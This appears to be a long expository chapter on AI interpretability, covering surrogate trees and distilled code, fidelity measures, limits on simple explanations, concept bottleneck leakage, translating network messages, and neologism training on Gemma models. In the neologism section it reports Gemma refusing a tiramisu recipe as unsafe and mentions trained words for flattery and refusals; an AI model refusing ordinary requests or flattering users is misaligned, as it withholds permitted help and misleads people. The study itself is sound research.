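The "at least m of n" form suits neural networks, whose units add up weighted evidence and respond when the total is high enough. It is awkward for a tree that tests one condition at a time, because the tree has to repeat some tests on different branches. Such a tree needs five tests to express "at least 2 of these 3 conditions" and 461 to express "at least 5 of these 10".

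TREPAN generates a case by drawing each feature separately from the range of values in the training data. In the laundry example, it would combine fabrics and weights that never occurred together in the pile, such as heavy silk and light polyester. These cases can be useful because the weight rule and the rule about silk and wool disagree on them, but TREPAN may also use some of its 15 tests on garments that nobody owns.

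Craven and Shavlik tried the program on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognizing DNA that codes for proteins, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, which learned its trees directly from the data.

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
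|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The networks had at most 40 hidden units, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Still, the trees copied from the networks were more accurate than the trees learned from the data on all four problems, although the difference on promoters could have been due to chance. The form of the tests does not explain the higher accuracy, because Craven and Shavlik also ran a program that used "at least m of n" tests but learned from the data alone, and TREPAN was more accurate than that program on all four problems.

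TREPAN's trees were also small, with 9 to 12 tests on average. For protein coding, C4.5 needed 155 tests and TREPAN needed 10. If every condition inside a test is counted, however, TREPAN's trees are larger than C4.5's on the other three problems, and about twice as large on promoters. Craven and Shavlik concluded from the counts that their trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but did not test them on readers.

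The table also shows how far a surrogate can mislead someone who reads it to find the model's faults. On promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4% of cases, the tree was wrong on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. Since there are only two possible answers, both must have been wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2 = 3.75% of cases. The tree therefore gave the right answer on about 60% of the network's mistakes, and a biologist who studied the tree would expect the network to get those cases right as well. On protein coding, the same calculation shows that the tree was right on about 40% of the network's mistakes.

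### From curves to code

TREPAN works with any model that can label cases. A method from Google needs a more cooperative model but gets a closer translation. Ravina, Sterling and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code*, started from a generalized additive model, which calculates its score as a sum:

M = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each function depends on only one feature, so anyone can plot it as a curve and see what that feature contributes. Large collections of small decision trees learn these curves most accurately, but they produce jagged lines with many tiny steps. Readers tend to ignore the small steps, and two readers may ignore different ones. Ravina and colleagues replaced each curve with a few straight segments, so that it fits into a line of ordinary code.

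To choose the points where the segments meet, the program starts with about 100 candidate positions along the horizontal axis, with equal shares of the data between them. A curve with five segments needs six points, and there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six positions from 100, so the program does not try them all. It adds one point at a time, always the one that brings the segments closest to the original curve, and recalculates the best heights for all the points at each step. When it has six, it replaces each in turn with the best candidate, which may be the same point. It repeats this until nothing changes, for at most ten rounds. Finally, it cuts each number to four significant digits.

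In one example, the model predicts whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend. Each curve has two segments, so the code for age consists of three points. It adds 3.13 to the score at age 18 and 0.59 at age 21, and subtracts 0.72 at age 46 and above. Having no prior offenses lowers the score by 0.84, and having 38 or more raises it by 2.15. A reader can work out that being 18 instead of 46 adds 3.85, more than the 2.99 added by having 38 prior offenses instead of none. A reader who objects to this can edit the numbers directly, as in any other program.

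Ravina and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. The table compares five-segment code with the additive model it came from, a forest of decision trees that could combine features freely, and five-segment curves learned directly from the data. The reoffending score is the chance that the model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. The credit score is the typical error in predicting a risk score, and the last two scores measure the quality of the top five results in a ranking.

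| Task | Free forest | Additive model | Code | Curves learned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (higher is better) | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| Credit risk (lower is better) | 3.128 | 3.495 | 3.494 | 3.643 |
| Web search (higher is better) | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.441 | 0.405 |
| Chrome Web Store (higher is better) | 0.461 | 0.460 | 0.454 | 0.448 |

Turning the curves into code barely reduced performance on the first three tasks. On credit risk and web search, the large loss came earlier, when the researchers chose an additive model, which cannot take account of how two features work together. On the Chrome Web Store data, the translation itself caused a small loss, about half of which they traced to two curves. One was too erratic to approximate well with five segments. The researchers regard such a loss as a warning about the original model, because if no simple curve can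 capture a behavior, people could not have understood it from the plot either. That may be so, but the erratic curve did help the model predict.

These scores measure accuracy, and two models with equal accuracy can still disagree about many individual defendants. Ravina and colleagues intend the code to replace the model, so engineers review the program that runs. Any difference from the original curves is therefore a change to the model and does not mislead readers of the code. It would be a serious gap if the code were only a description of the model.

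### What an average conceals

When a surrogate only describes a model that stays in use, people often judge it by its fidelity, the share of all cases in which it gives the same answer as the model. A surrogate can score well on this average and still be wrong about a whole group. Suppose a bank's model decides 10,000 loan applications, 200 of them from people who recently arrived in the country. A surrogate that gives the model's answer on the other 9,800 and the opposite answer on all 200 has a fidelity of 98% overall, but zero for the recent arrivals. Any of them who relies on the surrogate will be wrong about what the model decided in their case.

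An auditor could easily miss this. If she checks 100 applications at random, there is a 13% chance that none comes from a newcomer, in which case she will see perfect agreement. Even if the sample includes two, she will see 98% agreement and may be satisfied.

The problem is worse when the model detects something rare. If a fraud detector flags 2% of payments, a surrogate that labels every payment legitimate agrees with it 98% of the time, though it leaves out everything the detector has learned. Measuring the share of flagged payments that the surrogate also flags would reveal this, because that share is zero.

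TREPAN has the same weakness because it grows its tree to improve average fidelity. A node with only the newcomers, all misclassified, scores 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. A node with half of all applicants, 5% of them misclassified, scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so TREPAN expands that one first. With a limit of 15 tests, it might never expand the newcomers' node. Calculating fidelity separately for each group would help if someone knows which groups to check.

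### Fidelity against comprehensibility

Raising the limit on tree size would let TREPAN reach more of the small groups, but people would have more to read. In *Multiple-Knowledge Representations in Concept Learning* (1995), Van de Merckt and Decaestecker described the underlying problem as a conflict between classifying accurately and producing descriptions that people understand. They thought that no single representation could do both. They argued that people have the same difficulty when they try to explain a complex concept such as friendship, because they simplify it and lose part of what they know.

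The GEM system kept two versions of each concept. A neural network learned a few typical cases, called prototypes, and gave every new case the class of the nearest prototype. A second program then described the region around each prototype as a box, meaning a range of values for each measurement. Users could choose one box per prototype or as many boxes as were needed to describe the training cases exactly. For a simple description, they could also choose which kind of error to allow. A "complete" box covers every training case in the region but may include some that belong elsewhere, while a "discriminant" box may leave out cases that belong in order to exclude all those that don't.

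An example with points on a plane, where one of the two classes had slanted edges, illustrates the choice between a complete and a discriminant description. The complete description covered all of that class's training points with two boxes, but 13% of the points in the larger box belonged to the other class. The discriminant description included no points from the other class but covered only about 60% of the class it described.

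The discriminant boxes often gave no answer on medical data, where the task was to choose between three diabetes-related diagnoses using five clinical measurements. With small training sets, the network classified 98% of cases correctly, while the boxes were wrong on 1% and left 49% undecided. Larger training sets reduced the undecided share to 29%. Leaving a case undecided is a safer distortion than giving a wrong answer, because a reader can see that the rules do not cover her case. The fidelity score that Craven and Shavlik used does not distinguish undecided cases from wrong ones, since their trees always give an answer.

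Van de Merckt and Decaestecker measured what is lost in a description by comparing how many cases the two kinds of box left out. On the problem with slanted edges, allowing only boxes without intruders left out an extra 18% of test cases. On another artificial problem, where all the boundaries ran parallel to the axes, it left out an extra 0.2%. So the loss depended largely on whether the language suited the concept, as it did with Bloomfield's line.

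Ravina and colleagues made a similar comparison in their tests. People expect the risk of lending to someone to fall steadily as her last missed payment gets older, so the researchers tried forcing such curves to move in only one direction. This raised the typical error from 3.494 to 3.693 on the credit data and made no difference on the reoffending data.

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, cite the 1995 work for a trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility. They add that trees and rules extracted from a network often remain so technical that only experts can follow them, in which case the translation has lost fidelity without becoming comprehensible to most people.

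### Rudin's objection to surrogates

In 2019 Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. If a surrogate agreed with the original model on every case, people could use the surrogate instead of the original. If it disagrees on some cases, it misdescribes the original on those cases, and a defendant or patient whose case is among them receives a wrong explanation and has no way to know.

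One answer is that the original may be needed to find the surrogate. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees learned from the data, and Google's code was more accurate than curves of the same size learned directly, except on the reoffending task, where the difference was negligible. This is a reason to train an opaque model, but not to use it to make decisions about people. Once the surrogate exists, Rudin's argument for replacing the original with it still applies, and Ravina and colleagues do so.

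A stronger reply is that the original may be more accurate than any surrogate people can read. Replacing the heart disease network with its tree would have added about 27 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Rudin has disputed that such losses are common when the data are meaningful measurements, and the results on reoffending support her, since the code did as well as the free forest. The credit results don't support her, because letting the features interact reduced the error by about a tenth. Someone has to decide in each case whether the extra accuracy is worth having a model that nobody can check by reading it.

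The objection also assumes that whoever wants the explanation can choose the model. A regulator or journalist who can only submit cases to a company's model and see the answers cannot replace it. An imperfect surrogate may still be better than nothing if they use it to find possible faults and check each one on the model itself. They should not assume it will reveal every fault, because many of the promoter network's mistakes were missing from its tree.

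Besold and Uckelman's theory of explanation supports this more tolerant view. They hold that a reason explains something to a person if it is relevant to her question, lets her act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. An atomic model that physicists later abandoned could still explain a great deal. But Besold and Uckelman do not say how close to the truth a reason must be, and Rudin's objection depends on that. They add that surrogates suit only situations where inaccurate explanations are acceptable, and that legal liability may make inaccuracy hard to accept.

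### A limit from information theory

Rudin's argument leaves open whether a short surrogate could ever match a complicated model exactly. Rao (2025) addresses this in *The Limits of AI Explainability* using Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function f for every input. Rao's complexity gap theorem holds that if K(g) for a surrogate g is smaller than K(f) for the model f by more than a fixed constant, g and f give different answers for at least one input.

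If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) then could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. This proof is sound, and it does not need the constant.

It rests on three assumptions. An explanation must be a function that takes the same inputs as the model and returns the same kind of answer, which excludes prose and accounts of a single decision. Agreement must hold on every possible input, including inputs that never occur. Simplicity means having a short program, though a short program may still fall outside Michie's human window.

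The theorem also concerns the function a network computes, whatever the network's size, because K(f) is the length of the shortest program for that function. If a network with a million weights learns to tell perfectly whether a whole number under 1,000 is even, the theorem still allows one line of code to match it on every input. So a needlessly long model may have a short and perfect surrogate, and Rudin would be right that nobody needs the original. No general method can identify all such models, because no program can calculate K(f) for every function.

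The theorem guarantees only that the surrogate and its model differ on at least one input. That makes the surrogate unusable if a single error is unacceptable, but most people would be satisfied with one that differs from its model once in a billion cases. Rao also makes stronger claims, some of which do not hold as stated.

- Rao claims that a simpler explanation must have some error even on average over real data. This is false if the data leave out some inputs. Suppose a laundry model follows the 400-gram rule for every garment under two kilograms and something far more complicated for heavier ones. If nobody owns a heavier one, the simple rule has no error at all on real laundry.
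- For a yes/no function whose answers are random, Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. With 20 yes/no features there are 1,048,576 possible cases. A program could store the answers for the first three quarters of them and guess "no" for the rest. It would be about 25% shorter than the full list and wrong on only about one case in eight. The calculation in Rao's proof supports the claim only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the list.
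- For models whose output changes gradually, Rao gives a minimum error that applies to every explanation of a given length. But a model that always returns the same number also changes gradually, and a very short program copies it exactly.

A sound and more informative result applies to models whose output changes gradually. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the outputs for any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. We can describe such a model to within 0.1 by dividing the input space into equal cells and recording one number for each. This takes 5 cells for one feature, 64 for two and about a trillion for ten. Particular models may have shorter descriptions, but a general-purpose description quickly becomes too long to read as features are added.

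Rao also concludes that no regulation can allow unrestricted AI capabilities while ensuring both explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. The complexity gap theorem alone cannot establish this, because it does not show how often a simple explanation will be wrong. That frequency has to be measured, and the result depends on which inputs are tested.

### Simplified models on new kinds of input

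Researchers who study how language models work internally also rely on simplified versions. A model may represent each word with hundreds of numbers, too many to plot, so researchers reduce these to the few combinations that vary most and interpret the result. This assumes that the reduced model works like the full one. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by running the reduced models and comparing their predictions with the originals'.

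They first trained small language models on sequences of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict which type of bracket should close next, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open, even if it is far back. The models appeared to do this in two stages. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used the depth to find the matching bracket.

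The second layer does this by attention, comparing a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position and drawing information mainly from the best matches. The researchers reduced these lists to as few as four dimensions. Fidelity is usually measured by how often a surrogate makes the same prediction as the original model. On familiar patterns of nesting, with only the types of bracket changed, the reduced model did so nearly 100% of the time.

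The original model remained almost perfect on nesting patterns that had not occurred in training, but the reduced model often gave different outputs. Friedman and colleagues think the reduced lists kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. Coarse information is enough when few open brackets could be confused with one another. A researcher who studied only the reduced model would have underestimated what the original could do.

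Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. The researchers made the model attend only to its single best match, instead of reducing the lists. This version stayed faithful to the original on new patterns of nesting, but not on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. The original got about 75% of those right, and the simplified version did slightly better, so someone relying on the simplified version would have overestimated the original's accuracy. A simplified model that is faithful on one new kind of input may therefore not be faithful on another.

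The researchers then studied somewhat larger models that had learned to predict the next character in Java functions. When they reduced the attention lists, the simplified models consistently matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which had not been in the training data. Deeper nesting in the Java code made no visible difference, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap between Java and the other languages was widest where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one component that seemed to do this copying reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages, even though the researchers counted only characters that the original had predicted correctly.

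These were small models, and the code experiments simplified one component at a time. Interpreting a large model usually means simplifying many components at once, which could make the differences larger.

Friedman and colleagues expect that using more varied data to choose which dimensions to keep will help in some cases, but a feature that matters may still account for little of the variation in a model's numbers. In one demonstration from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and other colleagues took a small network that had learned to identify two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. When they kept only the two dimensions that varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its answers about the hard one were no better than chance. They had to keep at least four dimensions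 before those answers improved. A plot of the first two dimensions would have shown the easy feature clearly, with no sign that the network had learned the hard one.

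## Matching machine concepts to human words, and coining new ones

A surrogate lets people avoid a network's unnamed features, but some researchers would rather name the features. In 2017 OpenAI found a single value inside a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, consider this a fair first label but a risky one, because the value probably differs systematically from what people mean by sentiment, and people are less likely to look for the differences when the word is familiar. They would add a subscript M, for "machine", to remind readers that the concept is not a human one.

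A one-word label is harder to check than a rule. The laundry rule lists the garments it covers, so a reader can compare it with the program garment by garment. The word "sentiment" comes with no such list, and each reader interprets it in her own way, so nobody can calculate how much it differs from the machine's concept until someone decides whose meaning to use.

Researchers often find such labels by starting from the word. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) reviewed nine papers that connect networks' internal representations with concepts people understand, and six of them mentioned a method called concept activation vectors. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of a network produces for an input. To find the vector for "striped", a researcher runs the network on pictures of striped things and on other pictures, then looks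 for the direction that best separates the two sets of activations. But if most of the striped things are zebras, the direction may represent zebras instead of stripes. Holmberg and colleagues would therefore let people who know the subject decide which words fit.

### When one name carries one meaning

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, tried to define exactly when a word fits. They describe a machine and a person who look at the same input, such as a picture, and distinguish four sets of variables:

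- G, the causes in the world that produced the picture.
- M, the machine's internal representation of it.
- H, the concepts in the person's vocabulary.
- Z, the concepts that the machine and the person use to communicate. These are either a part of M or something that researchers extract from M.

A person's concepts need not match the causes in the world. Most people judge an apple's ripeness by its redness without knowing the biology behind it. People also have different vocabularies, so the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but useless in one for a patient.

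To decide which name belongs to which machine value, imagine that the person has a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the machine's values. She turns the knob for color. If exactly one value moves, and moves in a way she can follow, she can call that value "color". Marconato and colleagues call a representation aligned if this works for every concept that matters. (In AI safety, "alignment" usually concerns an AI system's goals, which is a different matter.) Applied to the person's vocabulary, their definition is

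Zⱼ = μⱼ(H_π(j), Nⱼ)

Here π(j) picks out the human concept that belongs to machine value j, μⱼ is the function that turns that concept into the value, and Nⱼ is random noise unrelated to anything else. The definition adds two conditions:

- Each machine value depends on only one human concept. As long as that concept stays fixed, changing the others makes no difference to the value.
- As the concept increases, the value on average always rises or always falls.

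Suppose a person describes sweaters by their weight w, in hundreds of grams, and the looseness of their knit k, from 0 to 10. A machine with the concepts Z₁ = 2w and Z₂ = 10 − k is aligned with hers. Z₂ falls as the knit gets looser, so she might call it "tightness".

A machine with Z₁ = w + k breaks the first condition. A 300-gram sweater with a looseness of 6 and an 800-gram one with a looseness of 1 both score 9. Someone who had named this value "weight" would think the machine could not distinguish a light sweater from a heavy one. A machine with Z₂ = (k − 5)² meets the first condition, since the value depends only on the knit, but breaks the second, because the tightest and loosest sweaters both score 25. Researchers had often treated the first condition, known as disentanglement, as a mark of interpretability. Marconato and colleagues conclude from cases like Z₂ that disentanglement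 alone is not enough.

They relax the definition for less tidy cases. A machine may hold the same concept twice, for example as a temperature in Celsius and again in Fahrenheit. It may also record a position as a distance and an angle where a person thinks of left-right and up-down, as long as the person can follow the conversion, which only a user study can establish. If one human concept affects another, the machine's values should reflect that. Heating a piece of metal changes its color, so changing the temperature should change the machine's values for both, while changing the color should change only the value for color.

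An aligned machine can still answer yes-or-no questions differently from a person. The value Z₁ = 2w rises steadily with weight, so "weight" is a suitable name for it. But if the machine classifies every sweater over 400 grams as heavy and the person's threshold is 600, their answers differ for all the sweaters in between. If those make up 15% of the pile, the distance between the two concepts of "heavy" is 15%. Marconato and colleagues allow stricter versions of the second condition for particular uses, and a version for yes-or-no concepts would also have to require matching thresholds.

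### Concept bottleneck models

A developer who wants named concepts can build them into the network instead of searching for them after training. Koh and colleagues proposed a design for this, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020.

1. People choose a set of concepts and mark, for each training picture, which of them apply.
2. A neural network learns to predict every concept from the picture, usually as a probability.
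3. A simple final layer, most often a weighted sum, learns to predict the class from these probabilities. It has no other access to the picture.
4. For each new picture, the model gives its answer together with the concept values and their weights, which serve as the explanation.

For example, suppose a model tells wasps from worker ants with two concepts, "wings" and "stripes". Its final layer calculates

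score = 4 × wings + 2 × stripes − 3

and answers "wasp" if the score is above zero. In one picture a wasp has folded its wings, and the network gives "wings" a probability of 0.2 and "stripes" 0.6. The score is 0.8 + 1.2 − 3 = −1, so the model answers "ant". A user who looks at the explanation sees that the value for wings is too low. She changes it to 1, the final layer recalculates the score as 4 + 1.2 − 3 = 2.2, and the answer becomes "wasp".

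Editing a surrogate such as a TREPAN tree would not have this effect, because the original network would go on making the same decisions. In a concept bottleneck model, the explanation consists of the numbers the decision depends on, so it cannot leave out anything the final layer used. But this does not guarantee that the number labeled "wings" represents only wings.

### Leakage

Suppose the same kind of model has to tell wasps from honeybees. Both have wings, so the "wings" value should not help. But if the developer trains both parts of the model together to classify as accurately as possible, the network may output a probability of 0.71 for every wasp and 0.70 for every honeybee. The final layer can then calculate 1,000 × (wings − 0.705), which is +5 for wasps and −5 for honeybees, and classify every picture correctly. Researchers call this leakage, because the "wings" value carries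 information about more than wings.

A reader would not notice the leak, because she takes both 0.70 and 0.71 to mean "probably winged" and reads in the explanation that the insect is a wasp because it has wings. The usual check on such models, counting how often the predicted concepts match people's labels, would not reveal it either, since both values count as correct.

Leakage can also make a user's accurate corrections produce wrong answers. If she sees the wings clearly and raises the value to 1, the final layer calculates 1,000 × 0.295 = 295 and outputs "wasp" whichever insect is in the picture, so the model misclassifies every honeybee.

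Marconato and colleagues measure leakage with a prediction task that the named concepts should not help with. Leakage is the best average log-likelihood achievable on the task with the concept values, minus the best achievable without them. If wasps and honeybees are equally common, the best score without the concept values is −1 bit. The leaked decimal raises the score to 0, so the leakage is 1 bit. If the decimal indicated the right insect only 90% of the time, the leakage would be 0.53 bits.

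Researchers first described the problem in 2021, and a 2022 experiment by Marconato and colleagues showed that it can arise even when nothing in training rewards it. They trained a network to report the shape and size of a white figure at the center of a black background, with correct labels for both. They then stopped training it, moved the figures toward the corners, and tested whether a second program could tell from the reported shape and size alone if each figure was nearer the top right or the bottom left. The second program did better than chance, which should not have been possible from shape and size alone. Because the network had never seen a figure away from the center, its reports of shape and size shifted with the position.

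The remedy depends on the cause. Some researchers blame the use of continuous values for yes-or-no concepts, and rounding every value to 0 or 1 would remove the leak from the insect model. But it would also hide uncertainty, because a blurred picture at 0.55 and a sharp one at 0.99 would both become 1. Rounding also doesn't suit a concept like size, which is a matter of degree. Marconato and colleagues give a broader explanation, that the values respond to something other than the concepts they are named for, and prove that aligned concepts cannot leak. Since a network may be aligned on familiar pictures but not on unfamiliar ones, they recommend detecting inputs unlike the training data and processing them separately.

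They also claim that if leakage is zero, the concept values contain no information beyond what their names describe. This is false, and their argument for it applies a standard inequality in the wrong direction. The test detects only information that helps with the chosen task. If the second decimal of "wings" recorded whether the picture was taken indoors, and wasps and honeybees appeared indoors equally often, a test based on predicting the species would find no leakage. To rule out leakage, a researcher therefore has to test for each kind of unwanted information separately.

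### Translating messages by the beliefs they produce

Alignment compares one machine value with one word, which is awkward when a machine uses many numbers for a single message. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied pairs of neural networks that learned to play cooperative games by sending each other lists of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. It was not obvious from the numbers whether the networks were sending their cars' coordinates at every step or only signaling when they entered the intersection.

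Translators between human languages usually learn from texts that exist in both, but no such texts exist for a language that networks invented. Andreas and colleagues relied instead on the principle that two messages mean the same thing if they leave a listener with the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. They represent a belief as a set of probabilities. If a listener in situation x_b receives message z, her belief about the speaker's situation x_a is

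β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

They calculate this with Bayes' rule from how often speakers send z in each situation. To judge a translation z′, they compare the beliefs that the two messages produce, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(x_a | z, x_b) · log [ p(x_a | z, x_b) / p(x_a | z′, x_b) ]

This measure is zero if the beliefs are identical and grows as they diverge. The program averages it over the situations in which speakers use the messages and picks the human phrase with the lowest average.

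Suppose a speaker must tell a listener which of three shapes she has in mind: a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon. Her language has a word for each, but the listener's has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. If she means the hexagon, "many" leaves the listener undecided between hexagon and octagon, a divergence of 1 bit. "Few" makes him certain that she means the triangle, so the divergence is infinite. Belief matching therefore translates "hexagon" as "many".

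But if the listener only has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small", then "few" is the more useful translation, because it guarantees that he pulls the right lever, though for a false reason. Andreas and colleagues rejected such translations because they wanted people to form true beliefs about what the networks were doing.

They also proved that a translation can reduce performance only by a limited amount if it gives the listener accurate beliefs. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average divergence is at most D (measured with natural logarithms), a listener who chooses the best action given his beliefs earns at most √(2D) less than one who shares the speaker's language. A divergence of 0.005 lowers the reward by at most 0.1. For the hexagon, D is 0.69 and the limit is 1.18, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. The theorem also assumes a simplified game with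 one message and one action.

For the driving game, the researchers recorded nearly 400 games between pairs of people, who exchanged more than 2,000 messages. They tested the translations on a simulated person, a program that guessed which of two situations a message came from and agreed with real people's guesses 77% of the time. It guessed correctly 57% of the time when belief matching translated the networks' messages, 50% with random phrases, and 45% with a more conventional method that chose the phrase people most often used in similar situations. When networks interpreted human messages, belief matching scored 61% and the other two methods scored the same as before.

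These gains are small. Two networks using their own language scored 85%, and the simulated person scored 77% on untranslated human messages, so most of the information was lost in translation. Belief matching also did best in two simpler games, one about identifying colors and the other about identifying pictures of birds. In the color game, the simulated person did slightly better with translated network messages than with human ones, which suggests the networks had found a more effective way to describe colors than people had.

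Belief matching and alignment can give different answers about whether a label is right. Suppose in some game every red object is a fire truck and every fire truck is red. "Red" and "fire truck" then leave a listener with the same belief, so belief matching cannot distinguish which one a message means. Alignment can do so by changing only the color, because a blue fire truck would show which of the two the machine responds to. But alignment needs a way to change one concept at a time, which is easy with drawings and much harder with photographs, while belief matching needs only a record of who said what in which situation.

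Alignment is too strict in other cases. A value that mixes color and shape fails alignment's first condition, yet a particular message might translate well as "red square". Belief matching would also expose the leak in the insect model. To anyone who knows the code, 0.71 means the insect is certainly a wasp, while "probably winged" leaves wasp and honeybee equally likely. The divergence between these two beliefs is 1 bit, equal to the leakage.

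### Training a new word

Belief matching can only choose among the phrases available to it, so if none comes close, even the best translation will be poor. Translators between human languages have the same problem. The Dutch word "gezelligheid", for example, means a sense of warmth and coziness in company, which takes most of a sentence to say in English. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines conceptualize the world differently enough to need new words, or neologisms, both to express human concepts to machines and to express machine concepts to people. They mention move 37 of the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and may have been based on a general concept that people still have no name for.

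The method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates its answers from the embeddings of the words in the prompt.

1. The researchers add a new word w to the vocabulary and copy the embedding of an existing word as a starting point.
2. They write prompts that use w in an ordinary sentence, such as "Give me a w answer", and pair each prompt with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected one that does not.
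3. They adjust the embedding of w until the prompts make the chosen answers more likely. All the other numbers in the model stay frozen.

The third step minimizes a quantity called the loss. Let r(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer y. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[r(y_c) − r(y_r)]) − log σ(β · r(y_c))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, here 0.2. The first term falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. Early experiments that lacked the second term went wrong, because the model could widen the gap by making both answers less likely, and its text degenerated. The second term prevents this by rewarding an increase in the chosen answer itself.

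Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt does not contain w. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained only 4,096 numbers for each new word, compared with 3.4 million for a standard way of adjusting the whole model.

Hewitt and colleagues tried three new words on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The first was for length. They took 700 instructions, added a request such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words", and replaced "ensure" with the new word. With "ensure", Gemma never met the length requirement on the test instructions, and its tiramisu recipe was 344 words too short. With the new word, it met the requirement much more often, and its recipe was the right length, partly because it added troubleshooting tips and variations.

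The second word was for diversity. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote several answers to each instruction. Each time, it was shown its earlier answers and asked for something different. Each new answer served as the chosen one and the previous answer as the rejected one. The test was to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding it within 10 guesses and a 99% chance within 40. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% after 100 guesses. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chances rose substantially.

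Both results are more about controlling the model than about filling gaps in English. "Between 600 and 1,000 words" and "a different answer" are clear requests, but Gemma could not follow them reliably, and the new words helped.

The researchers intended the third word to help people learn something about the model. Gemma answered each of 50 instructions seven times and rated its own answers from 1 to 5. The best-rated answer became the chosen one and the worst-rated the rejected one, so the new word should have come to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. When the researchers asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma later rated them 3.8 on average. When they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good, it rated them 3.2. In the tiramisu example, Gemma gave a recipe in response to the first request and refused the second, saying that cooking with hazardous ingredients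 was unsafe.

This shows that Gemma gives its own refusals low marks. But the difference of 0.6 points is small, perhaps because Gemma gives most answers a 4, and it comes from comparing the new word only with its own negation. Showing that Gemma's "good" differs from the ordinary word would require making the same two requests in plain English and comparing the ratings.

### Asking the model what its new word means

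People can't tell what a new word means just by seeing it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* that the model can often explain it. They trained new words for seven concepts on a later Gemma model and then asked it questions such as "What are some synonyms for w?" Although its training had included no descriptions of the words, the model described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

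Such a description might be made up, so the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and tested whether the model behaved the same way. They scored each version by how much of the gap between the model's normal behavior and the training examples it closed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, wrote the long descriptions by summarizing Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word.

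| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. In an informal trial, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the new word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also cut the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not learned the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

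Like the false translation of "hexagon" as "few", "lack" makes the listener, here a language model, do the right thing, but a person who relied on it would misunderstand the concept. The long description for wrong answers, which tells the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters and to avoid complete sentences, has a similar fault. It produced even higher scores for wrongness than the training examples did, but a wrong answer can still be fluent. So the substitution test shows whether a description has the right effect on a machine, but a separate test with people is needed to find out whether they learn the right concept from it.

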